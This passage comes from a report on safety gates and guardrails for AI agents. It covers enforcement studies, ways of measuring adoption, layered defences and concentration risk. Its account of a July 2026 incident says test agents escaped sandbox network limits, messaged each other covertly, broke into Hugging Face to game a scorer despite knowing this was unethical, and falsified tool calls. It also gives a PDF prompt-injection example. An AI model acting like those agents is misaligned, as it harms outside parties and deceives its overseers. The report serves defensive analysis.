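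They then examined the rules for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%). Of those 93, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The 33 requirements that code could not enforce involved things like tone, invented facts or common sense. Code could enforce some of these if a company accepted a cruder rule. For example, an airline could replace "offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks" with a rule that blocks the payment tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

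Finally, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks. Both versions had the full policy in their prompts.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

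Violations fell to zero with the checks, which was certain to happen because the study counted only violations its code could detect, and the code blocked every one. The violation rate in set-ups without checks ranged from 20% to 78%. The rate was highest in tests where simulated users tried to manipulate a medical agent with very general tools.

The effect on task success is more informative, because the checks could have lowered it. Task success rose in every row, although the airline agent's gains were small and could be due to chance, since it had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agents did better because a blocked call returned an error message explaining the problem, so they could try something else. A gate should therefore return the reason for a block. Log-only mode also can't fully predict the effect of enforcement, because the agent never has a refusal to respond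 to.

The study is good evidence that safety checks don't have to make agents less useful, but it has limits. It covers three specialised agents with fixed sets of tools, and complete rules are much harder to write for a general-purpose agent. Language models generated the medical policy, so it may not match what a hospital would require. GPT-5 broke the airline's rules less often than GPT-4o, so stronger models may gain less from the checks. The checks in the study also matched the written policy, but at a real company they might rely on an outdated supplier list and block legitimate work.

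Speed is a smaller concern. In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request. Upkeep can be a bigger burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

### Giving the rules an owner

Someone has to do this maintenance, and product work often takes priority. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop at an organisation where one officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements for AI into technical language. Seven of the eight participants surveyed afterwards agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. The sample is tiny and the workshop covered legal compliance rather than agent gates, but a gate's owner is likely to face the same competition for time.

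PayPal divides the work between administrators of the shared platform and administrators in each business unit. The email company could similarly make an engineer responsible for the gate and the accounts department responsible for the supplier list. Someone also needs the authority to fix a wrong decision quickly. If a genuine supplier has to wait three days for an exception, employees will probably send the invoice from their own email accounts, where the gate can't check it.

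### Sharing settings through the repository

The easiest way to give a team the same rules is to store them in the repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and history. Everyone who downloads the project then gets the rules, and colleagues can review a change before accepting it.

These files differ in how much they can enforce. Context files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, only instruct the model, settings files can change what the harness permits, and hooks can run a script that blocks an action. Teams mostly share context files. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster et al., 2026) found hooks in only 101 of the 4,738 repositories that had any agent configuration.

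If a team copied the same files into fifty repositories by hand, the copies would soon differ. Microsoft's Agent Package Manager (APM) is meant to prevent this. A developer lists the packages the project needs in a manifest file, and APM downloads them and puts their contents in the folders where each agent looks for them. A lockfile records the exact package versions and where APM put the files.

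Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager*, studied 126 public repositories that use APM. In 99 of them (79%), developers added APM without changing their existing agent files, and 62% of the repositories now contain both APM-managed and hand-maintained files. A security team that updates a shared package can't assume the update has replaced every old instruction.

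The manifest is also an incomplete record. Manifests in 33 repositories named Claude as a target, but lockfiles showed that APM had installed files for Claude in 61. Lapprakobkit and colleagues therefore recommend checking the lockfile after each installation or update. Their study describes how people use APM. It didn't measure whether agents behaved better or caused fewer accidents, so it doesn't show that using APM improves safety or is associated with it.

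*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between shared agent configuration and results, although it measured code quality, not safety. The study compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that didn't. Among projects with no earlier AI coding tools, adopting agents was associated with a 53% rise in code complexity in those with no shared agent configuration and a 27% rise in those with some. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 24% and 14% respectively.

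This association may not be causal, because teams that write down rules for their agents may also review code more strictly or use better models. The timing makes causation harder to establish, because only 3.8% of the configured projects in this comparison had committed their first configuration file before the month they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating". They recorded only whether the files existed, so a careful policy counted the same as a placeholder.

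Their separate analysis of company repositories is more worrying for maintenance, because 73.8% of the configuration files never changed after the first commit. Some may not have needed to change, but a policy written for an agent that could only read email will be out of date once the agent can send it.

Teams therefore shouldn't rely on memory to prompt a review. The email company could require one whenever someone gives the agent a new tool, changes its model, updates its framework or changes who manages the supplier list. Wu suggests testing a rule during these reviews by disabling it and rerunning an incident it should catch. If the result is the same with the rule on and off, the rule has no effect.

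## How adoption is measured and what the numbers show

The email company can test its own gate by attempting a forbidden call, but nobody can run that test on every company's agents. Researchers and buyers therefore use public traces, such as stars, downloads and configuration files, to judge how widely safety tools have spread. Most of these traces show only that someone noticed or downloaded a tool, not that it blocks anything.

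### Stars and contributors

A star on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects, works like a bookmark. Adding one takes one click, and the person who adds it may never install the code. People rarely remove stars, so a project can keep them long after its users have left.

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of stars each of 15 agent frameworks has with the number of people who have contributed code to it. The data run to March 2026 and cover 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and 86,241 commits (saved changes). The table shows six of the frameworks.

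| Framework | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 |
| LangChain | about 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 19,699 | 438 | 22.2 |
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 |
| Langflow | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 |
| MetaGPT | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 |

Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, had more stars than LangChain but about an eighth as many contributors. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations spread on social media. Its growth slowed sharply within a few months.

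Some stars may not reflect real interest. Zhang and colleagues flagged a star if it had at least two of three warning signs: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received 50 or more stars in the same hour. They flagged 27.7% of Langflow's stars, 16.8% of AutoGPT's and 5.9% of the OpenAI Agents SDK's, and treated rates below 5% as ordinary noise. The flags don't prove fraud, since a popular demonstration also brings in bursts of new users. But an earlier study they cite identified six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. A few thousand stars on a new gate are therefore poor evidence that anyone uses it.

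Contributor counts are a better sign of adoption than stars, because people who fix a tool have usually tried to use it. Zhang and colleagues use the number of contributors as their measure of adoption, and they conclude that popularity is unreliable because stars and contributor counts don't match. They had no data on downloads or deployments, so they couldn't tell whether LangChain has more working agents per star than Langflow. A small, finished gate could also protect thousands of agents without attracting many outside contributors.

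The figures on returning contributors are more useful to a team worried about maintenance. Fewer than 35% of AutoGPT's early contributors made another change within 360 days. Microsoft Agent Framework reached 69% within 150 days, but 58% of its early contributors showed signs of working for Microsoft. About 45% of LangChain's 569 early contributors came back, and almost none of the 569 had a visible link to the company behind it. LangChain's return rate is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on one employer's budget.

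Agents can now write pull requests too, so the number of pull requests is a weaker sign of human interest. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, found visible signs of AI involvement in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests from 48 projects, and in 68.8% of those from one project, the database ClickHouse. The true overall share is probably higher, because many people leave no such sign.

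### What a download count includes

PyPI logs every request for a package file. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists some of the fields in each record, including the package's version, the program that downloaded it and the version of Python. PyPI can't record whether the package ever ran.

Much of the download traffic comes from continuous integration (CI), the automated builds that many teams run whenever a developer changes the code. A build often starts on a clean machine and installs every package again. If one team's build server installed a gate 15 times a day, it would add 450 downloads in 30 days, even if no agent ever called the gate. Download counts can also be too low, because a company may download a package once, put it in a container image and run that image on a thousand servers.

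Sites that count downloads handle these problems differently. PyPI Stats, run by the Python Software Foundation, excludes downloads by known mirrors (servers that copy the registry). pepy.tech includes CI traffic in its standard totals. A Linux Foundation dashboard has shown 38 package downloads for NeMo Guardrails, while pepy.tech counted 479,164 in 30 days. The dashboard was most likely missing nearly all of the data.

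Counts from a single site can also change quickly. pepy.tech's *langgraph* recorded 43.5 million downloads of LangGraph in the 30 days to about the end of September 2026. By about 20 November, the 30-day count was 61.4 million, a rise of 41% in seven weeks. New users may account for some of the increase, but a few large companies could also raise the count by changing how their builds work.

The mix of versions gives some idea of how much download traffic is automatic. In the quarter that pepy.tech's *langchain* covers, the third most downloaded version of LangChain was 0.1.11, with 9.9 million downloads, although the latest release was 1.4.8. Few people would choose such an old version by hand, so these downloads more plausibly come from automated systems that repeatedly install the same pinned version.

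### Safety packages beside the frameworks

Comparing a safety package with a framework is fairer when both counts come from the same site. The table uses pepy.tech's entries for *langchain-core*, *nemoguardrails*, *agent-memory-guard*, *agent-action-guard* and *langchain-agent-memory-guard*, and its November figure for LangGraph. The 30-day periods end on different dates between late October and early December 2026, so small differences between rows mean little.

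| Package | Purpose | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core | Shared core of LangChain | 157,999,871 |
| langgraph | Agent framework | 61,354,736 |
| nemoguardrails | NVIDIA's guardrails library | 479,164 |
| agent-memory-guard | OWASP's protection for agents' stored memory | 11,041 |
| agent-action-guard | Classifier that screens agents' actions | 1,609 |
| langchain-agent-memory-guard | Adapter that connects OWASP's tool to LangChain | 437 |

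Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an OWASP tool that screens everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, because text that an attacker plants there can influence the agent in later sessions. The tool's LangChain adapter is still at version 0.1.0, released in May, although the main package had a new release in October. The main package had about 25 times as many downloads as the adapter, so most of its users either don't use LangChain or connect the tool in some other way.

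langchain-core had about 330 downloads for each download of NeMo Guardrails, and about 360,000 for each download of the OWASP adapter. These ratios aren't adoption rates. Other packages, including LangGraph, install langchain-core automatically, and many programs built on LangChain are simple chatbots that take no actions. Only agents that keep a memory need OWASP's tool. Still, the gap for the adapter is too wide for such distortions to explain away. If they inflated langchain-core's count a hundred times more than the adapter's, there would still be 3,600 downloads of langchain-core for each one of the adapter. It is safe to conclude that very few LangChain projects use this adapter.

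The comparison is much less informative about NeMo Guardrails, because Red Hat supports the library on its own platform and customers there may never download it from PyPI. More importantly, a developer who relies on the sandbox in Codex or on a cloud provider's built-in filter downloads no separate safety package. Low download counts for add-on packages therefore don't rule out much wider use of built-in protection.

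NeMo Guardrails' 479,164 downloads include an unknown number of tests and abandoned trials. About 49,000 of its downloads over the last quarter were of versions 0.11.0 and 0.14.1, while the latest release was 0.25.0. Some of these may come from live systems that nobody has updated, which would be a maintenance problem not visible in the total.

pepy.tech's *pydantic-ai-shields* is a warning against ranking tools by a single month. This set of guardrails for Pydantic AI had 246,634 downloads in 30 days, or about 8,200 a day on average, but only about 2,900 on the latest day. Weekends can cause dips like this, and so can the end of one company's automated job.

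### Dependents, named customers and combined scores

A dependent is another project that lists a tool among the packages it needs. Ecosyste.ms' *langchain*, an index entry from about May 2024, lists 1,062 dependent packages and 18,663 dependent repositories for LangChain. Dependents are harder to inflate by accident than downloads, because a hundred builds of the same project count as one dependent. But an abandoned student exercise counts as much as a bank's payment system, and the index can't include private code. It would also miss most gateways and sidecars, because they run outside the agent's program and the agent's code doesn't need to list them.

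Some projects instead name their customers, whom a prospective buyer can ask about the tool. LangGraph's PyPI page lists Klarna, Replit and Elastic, but not when they started using it or for how many agents. NVIDIA's count of organisations that use its platform also leaves out these details.

Combining several measures doesn't remove their faults. *AgentPulse* (2026) collects 18 signals for each of 50 agents. One part of its score, called ecosystem health, gives 30% of the weight to the number of contributors, 20% to the share of reported issues closed, 30% to how recently the project was updated and 20% to users' ratings. The points for recent updates fall to zero after 60 days, so two otherwise identical agents could differ by 0.3 on a scale that runs to about 1 just because one was stable and needed no changes for two months. Agents with no public repository or marketplace listing score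 zero on the adoption signals. *AgentPulse* describes this as a limit of the measurement, but a reader who sees only the ranking could easily mistake the zero for a lack of users.

### Searching public code for controls

Researchers can also search repositories for files that a team uses to control its agents. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026) looked for what they call a methodological harness, which is the shared files and practices a team uses to direct its agents, as distinct from the program around the model.

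Researchers started with a dataset of 116,211 GitHub repositories in which coding agents had opened pull requests by the end of July 2025. They selected all 2,807 in the dataset's popular group, which had more than 100 stars, and 1,000 from each of three less popular groups. They managed to copy 5,435 of these repositories and used a program to search them for particular files. An `AGENTS.md` file, for example, counted as guidance for agents. A `CODEOWNERS` file, which names the people responsible for different parts of the code, counted as a sign that the team limits what agents may do alone.

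| Stars | Share of all 116,211 repositories | At least one mechanism | Instruction file for agents | `CODEOWNERS` file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2.4% | 65.3% | 51.2% | 22.4% |
| 10 or more, outside the popular group | 3.2% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| 1 to 9 | 13.7% | 33.7% | 26.8% | 5.6% |
| None | 80.7% | 17.4% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| All, weighted by group size | 100% | 21.7% | 16.2% | 3.7% |

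A study of only popular projects would have reported a figure three times too high for the whole population. Many studies of open-source software leave out projects with few stars, so their results may be skewed in the same way.

Most of the 21.7% comes from instruction files, which a model can ignore. The other files include `CODEOWNERS` and pull request templates, which were common before coding agents existed, so a team may have added them for other reasons. The figure is therefore not the share of repositories with a safety tool. The result can also depend on which files are counted. In a pilot, Díaz and colleagues counted any automated workflow as a limit on agents' autonomy, but they dropped this criterion because it flagged 88% of pull requests.

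The estimate could be too low or too high. The program recognised only standard file names, so it missed teams that used others. But every repository in the dataset had used agents by July 2025, and early users may be better organised than those who came later.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the adoption of safety tools by examining agents' code in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. For each project, they recorded how the agent could act, which safeguards were in the code and what the developers tested.

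Safeguards were common. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 92.6% had some form of approval or authorisation and 69.6% had some form of sandboxing or isolation. The first of these categories is broad, since it includes a password-like token that protects a program's local interface, which wouldn't stop an agent's bad decision. Tests for attacks were much rarer:

- 137 projects (87.3%) had ordinary software tests.
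- 95 (60.5%) had tests related to security or safety.
- 8 (5.1%) had tests with prompt injections or other adversarial inputs.

A project can therefore contain a sandbox but never test whether a malicious email gets past its other controls. Dai and colleagues also found that projects often protected one route to an action but left another less clearly protected. They counted safeguards in the code without testing them or checking whether users had switched them on. They didn't measure how consistently reviewers would classify the same project, so small differences between the percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

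The 69.6% is higher than the nine in 30 from the 2025 AI Agent Index, possibly because the Index includes many business products that aren't open source. Open-source coding agents may be more likely to have a sandbox, or to have one that outsiders can find.

Gao and colleagues audited 50 repositories for rules about AI-assisted contributions. These rules govern what a project accepts into its code, not what an agent may do while it runs. The researchers chose projects to cover different kinds of risk and ownership, so the percentages don't describe GitHub as a whole. In June 2026, 58% had instruction files for agents and half had at least one rule or other cue about AI contributions. None had a project-wide arrangement that covered risk levels, evidence requirements, human responsibility and checks before acceptance.

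Six of the 50 projects (12%) had at least one local rule that a machine could read or an automated workflow enforced. None met the demanding four-part definition of a machine-readable AI policy used by Gao and colleagues, who were developing a file format designed to meet it. Researchers can count files much more reliably than they can judge whether those files form a policy. When a second person checked 15 of the projects, the two reviewers agreed fully on whether files such as `AGENTS.md` existed. Most of their disagreements were about whether scattered rules amounted to a project-wide arrangement.

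Among searches of public code, the count of hooks by Galster and colleagues comes closest to measuring enforcement. It works out to about 2% of repositories with agent configuration. The count is an imperfect measure because some hooks only tidy up code, and a team can enforce its rules elsewhere.

### Private companies and surveys

Many of the agents with access to customers' records or company money belong to private companies, and their settings rarely appear in public code. For example, a search of GitHub for agent safety files would probably miss PayPal's gateway. Its main components, Envoy and Open Policy Agent, also have many uses unrelated to AI, so their download counts wouldn't show how widely they are used to make agents safer.

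Surveys can reach these companies, but they depend on what people know and are willing to admit. An employee may know that the company bought a gate without knowing that it is still in log-only mode. People also misjudge their own work. Díaz and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Asking companies whether they "use guardrails" would probably produce a higher adoption figure than inspecting their settings. It would be better to ask for the date of the last blocked call, because someone would have to look it up.

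### The missing measurement

The share of running agents that have a safety tool in enforcing mode would show how widely these tools are adopted, but nobody has published that figure for the whole industry. The nearest equivalents cover single products, such as Perplexity's figure for sandboxed sessions and Anthropic's for Claude Code sessions without permission checks. Both companies could report these figures because they run the products and keep records of their use.

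Cloud providers could do something similar for their customers' agents without naming anyone. Amazon's AgentCore, for example, already distinguishes policies that block from policies that only log, so Amazon could presumably count how many customers use blocking policies. Such counts would still leave out agents that run on a company's own servers, so someone would have to estimate their number separately.

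Whoever publishes the figure would also have to decide what to count. Suppose a company has ten agents and eight of them have a gate in enforcing mode, but the other two make 90% of the tool calls. The company could report that it protects 80% of its agents, although only 10% of all tool calls pass through an enforcing gate. The policy applied to those calls may also block almost nothing. A useful report would give the share of agents and the share of tool calls covered, the kinds of action the policy can block, and when someone last tested it with a forbidden call.

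## Why no single tool can cover the risk across an industry

Even if every company published such figures, a high adoption rate for one tool wouldn't show that the industry's agents were safe. The tool would still check only part of what each agent does. It would also do nothing about agents at companies that don't use it, and those agents can harm people who have no connection with the companies.

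### Three failures that need different tools

Suppose the email company lets its agent pay suppliers as well as write to them, and something goes wrong three weeks in a row.

In the first week, a supplier's PDF contains an instruction in tiny print for any AI to treat the invoice as already approved. A guardrail that screens documents before the model receives them has a fair chance of catching this misleading document.

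In the second week, the agent writes a script to tidy up old invoices, and a mistake in the script deletes the payroll records. Nobody attacked the company, so the guardrail had no suspicious text to find. The agent had an excessive permission, because it could change the whole accounts folder when it needed only the invoices. A sandbox limited to the invoices would have protected the payroll records from any mistake in the script.

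In the third week, an employee tells the agent to pay a real supplier for a delivery that never happened, planning to split the money with the supplier. The request is ordinary, the supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so a guardrail and a sandbox would both allow the payment despite its harmful purpose. A gate could help by requiring a second person to check the payment against the delivery records, and an audit log could help an accountant notice the pattern later.

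A tool's position also limits what it can check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tested real controls and confirmed that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits.

### What a second layer adds

The usual answer is to use several tools so that one catches what another misses, which security engineers call defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that although everyone recommends layers, nobody says what each one is worth.

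How much protection a safety tool adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the other tools. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmful tool calls, and each of two tools misses 10% of them. The first tool lets 100 through. If the second tool's failures are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 calls get past both (1%). But if it misses half of those 100, 50 calls get past both (5%), five times as many, even though its overall miss rate is still 10%.

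The more safeguards are layered, the more it matters whether their failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

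Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real checks fall between these extremes, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them harmful enough to block. One check was AgentTrust's rule engine, which compares an action's text with 174 patterns. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both if independent | Actually got past both |
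|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed actions almost independently of each other, but the two judges missed many of the same ones. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help. Some of the overlap was probably because certain actions are hard for any model to assess, but Yang couldn't tell how much.

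A tool's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in a combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule engine's misses by a fifth but added nothing to a panel of three judges, because the judges had already caught every harmful action that the new rules detected. Adding the original rules to a panel of three judges stopped 17 to 28 more harmful actions, depending on the judges, while adding a fourth judge stopped 0 to 13 more. Both ranges count a request for human review as a miss. If a person reliably handles such requests, the advantage of the rules over a fourth judge is much smaller.

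Most of the test actions came from AgentTrust's own project, and nobody was trying to defeat the checks. On 558 risky pieces of code from another team, every check missed more than half. When rules were paired with judges, their failures were only about halfway between fully shared and independent. An attacker who knows the rules could also write actions that none of them match. A company should choose tools that work in different ways, so that they are less likely to miss the same risks, and then test the whole combination on its own cases.

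Layers also add false alarms, because any one of them can stop a harmless call. If two tools each wrongly flag 1% of harmless calls and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 2%. A third or fourth tool could add so many alerts that people stop reading them, which would weaken the human layer.

### The companies that don't use the tool

Even a well-chosen combination of tools protects only the agents it covers. Suppose all of the industry's agent deployments are equally risky, and 80% of them use a tool that stops 90% of harm. Those deployments still cause 8% of the original harm (0.8 × 0.1), and the deployments without the tool cause another 20%. So 28% of the harm remains, and about 71% of it comes from deployments without the tool (20 ÷ 28).

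| Deployments using the tool | Harm the tool stops | Harm that remains | Share of remaining harm from non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 71% |
| 80% | 99% | 20.8% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 53% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | None |

If a fifth of deployments don't use a safety tool, even a perfect version would leave 20% of the harm in place. Raising the tool's success rate from 90% to 99% would be a large technical improvement, but it would reduce total harm slightly less than persuading half of the non-users to install the existing version.

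Real deployments aren't equally risky. Non-users may have simple agents that only read calendars, in which case the table exaggerates their share of the harm. Or they may be the most careless companies. If their deployments were three times as risky as the others, 49% of the total harm would remain, and 88% of that would come from non-users. Nobody has the data to say which case is closer to the truth. A company that runs its tool in log-only mode also counts as a non-user here, since the tool doesn't stop anything in that mode.

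Much of this harm can fall on others, which also gives non-users less reason to change. The email company could have an excellent gate and still lose money because a supplier's unprotected agent sent it forged invoices.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to contact one another and reach the internet.

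The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

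The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents looked for a way to cheat. They already had a shortcut to the answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly a search for clues about that scorer. METR (2026), in its copy of the investigation, adds that OpenAI's scoring apparently included no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

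By August, Wijk and colleagues had read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical before joining in. Earlier reports had suggested that the agents might not have understood what they were doing, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not even have considered it cheating. The recorded reasoning is better evidence than those reports, although it comes from a selection of transcripts.

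### Who was harmed

Hugging Face suffered most. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of its production systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

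The agents accessed much less of Hugging Face's customer data than this level of access might suggest. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. They also read some records of search queries.

OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents also used four other people's accounts during the incident, on four other services. In two of those accounts, the agents only read information. The agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI says they didn't affect its customers' data.

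None of these outsiders chose the safeguards on OpenAI's test. A better gate on Hugging Face's own agents would have made no difference, because the attacking agents belonged to someone else.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it wasn't using them in this test. It had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the harness, system prompt and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

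These are tests on past behaviour, and the agents might have acted differently with the safeguards on. Still, OpenAI used the safeguards in its products but not in its test environment, so a survey that counted OpenAI as one adopter would have missed the deployment where the risk was greatest.

OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI investigated an outage that the agents had caused, fixed the faults it found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped much on 27 June, because the existing one had already raised the alarm. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they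 can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and calls for several independent controls for each security goal. OpenAI's old set-up had more than one control, but agents could get around its network limits through a shared service for downloading software. OpenAI has since added separate network limits around each sandbox and around the wider system, so a single failure should not defeat both.

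The investigation also had an independence problem. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents often adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the attacking agents' transcripts also contained tool calls that those agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The main findings are probably sound, since the researchers checked samples themselves and OpenAI reached similar conclusions. But the incident shows why a log and the model that reviews it shouldn't both depend on the system under investigation.

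### When everyone depends on one tool

Even if non-users cause most of the remaining harm, putting every agent behind the same popular gate would let one flaw expose the whole industry at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. No attacker was involved; the damage was widespread because the update reached so many machines running the same program.

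Suppose 1,000 companies use the same gate, which has a 1% chance each year of developing a flaw that makes it useless. On average, ten companies a year lose their protection, but in most years none do, and in about one year in 100 all 1,000 lose it together. If the companies instead divide evenly among ten equally good gates with independent flaws, the average is still ten. At least one gate fails in about one year in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), but this usually affects only 100 companies, and all ten gates will almost never fail in the same year.

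Using several gates therefore makes a disaster much less likely in this example, although it doesn't reduce the average harm. Avoiding a disaster matters because the people who could help one company recover can't help a thousand at once. Attackers also have more reason to study a popular gate, since a single method would work against many targets.

A widely used open-source gate also has advantages. It is likely to have more people testing it and paying for repairs, while ten small projects might each have one overworked maintainer. Some of the ten could be abandoned, like LLM Guard. Dividing the market only helps if each alternative is good enough to use.

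Counting products can also overstate their variety, because two gates from different companies may use the same policy engine, classifier or language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about this in software development, where similar models may write, defend and test the code. It cites research on many pairs of models, which found that more capable models make more similar errors. If this trend continues, each AI judge may become more accurate but catch fewer of the errors that the others miss.

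The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues for portable defences that keep working when a company changes its models or suppliers. The alliance, a Linux Foundation project, also says that portability encourages diverse solutions. Portability is a sensible way to get wide coverage without relying on one product, because companies could run different gates but connect them in the same way. But a fault in that shared connection could disable every gate that uses it.

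Red Hat's technology chief, Chris Wright, makes a related argument for open models, saying that relying on a few closed providers concentrates risk. Red Hat sells products built on open-source software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Open code doesn't remove the danger, because all the companies that install the same open gate share its flaws, but they can repair it without waiting for the supplier.

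During the July incident, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers. If every available model had carried the same guardrail, they would have had nothing to switch to. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but says this isn't an argument against guardrails on commercial models.

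### Would better models make the tools unnecessary?

A different proposal is to align the models, so that they reliably do what their developers and users intend. An aligned model wouldn't carelessly delete payroll records or attack another company to pass a test. If every agent ran on such a model, a gate might seem like a lot of effort to block actions that no agent would attempt.

Better models can reduce some kinds of mistake. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 broke the airline's rules much less often than the older GPT-4o did.

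But more capable models haven't reliably behaved better. The research model behind most of the July attack was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI reviewed this model's training, it found that attempts to explore systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. Some attempts had succeeded and earned a reward, which encouraged more. Agents were also more likely to join the unauthorised message board when they had longer to work, which is worrying for companies that want agents because they can work on a hard problem for hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

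Other developers share OpenAI's problem. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. Maxwell adds that Anthropic and Meta have reported AI systems breaking into outside organisations, and that a Google model reached three real companies' systems during a security test. A configuration error had left the Google model's internet access on. The known cases show that developers can't yet promise a model that needs no outside limits, but many come from difficult tests, some with safeguards off, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

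A falling error rate may not reduce total harm, because companies will probably give better agents more work. If an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and 10 are harmful, a model that is ten times safer reduces that to one. But if the company then runs twenty times as many calls, it will have 20 harmful calls a day, twice as many as it started with.

Even if developers combine several methods of training models to behave well, those methods may fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One is that a developer under pressure may skip any technique that makes its model less useful. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. But it gives developers a reason to keep some protection outside the model that doesn't depend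 on the training having worked.

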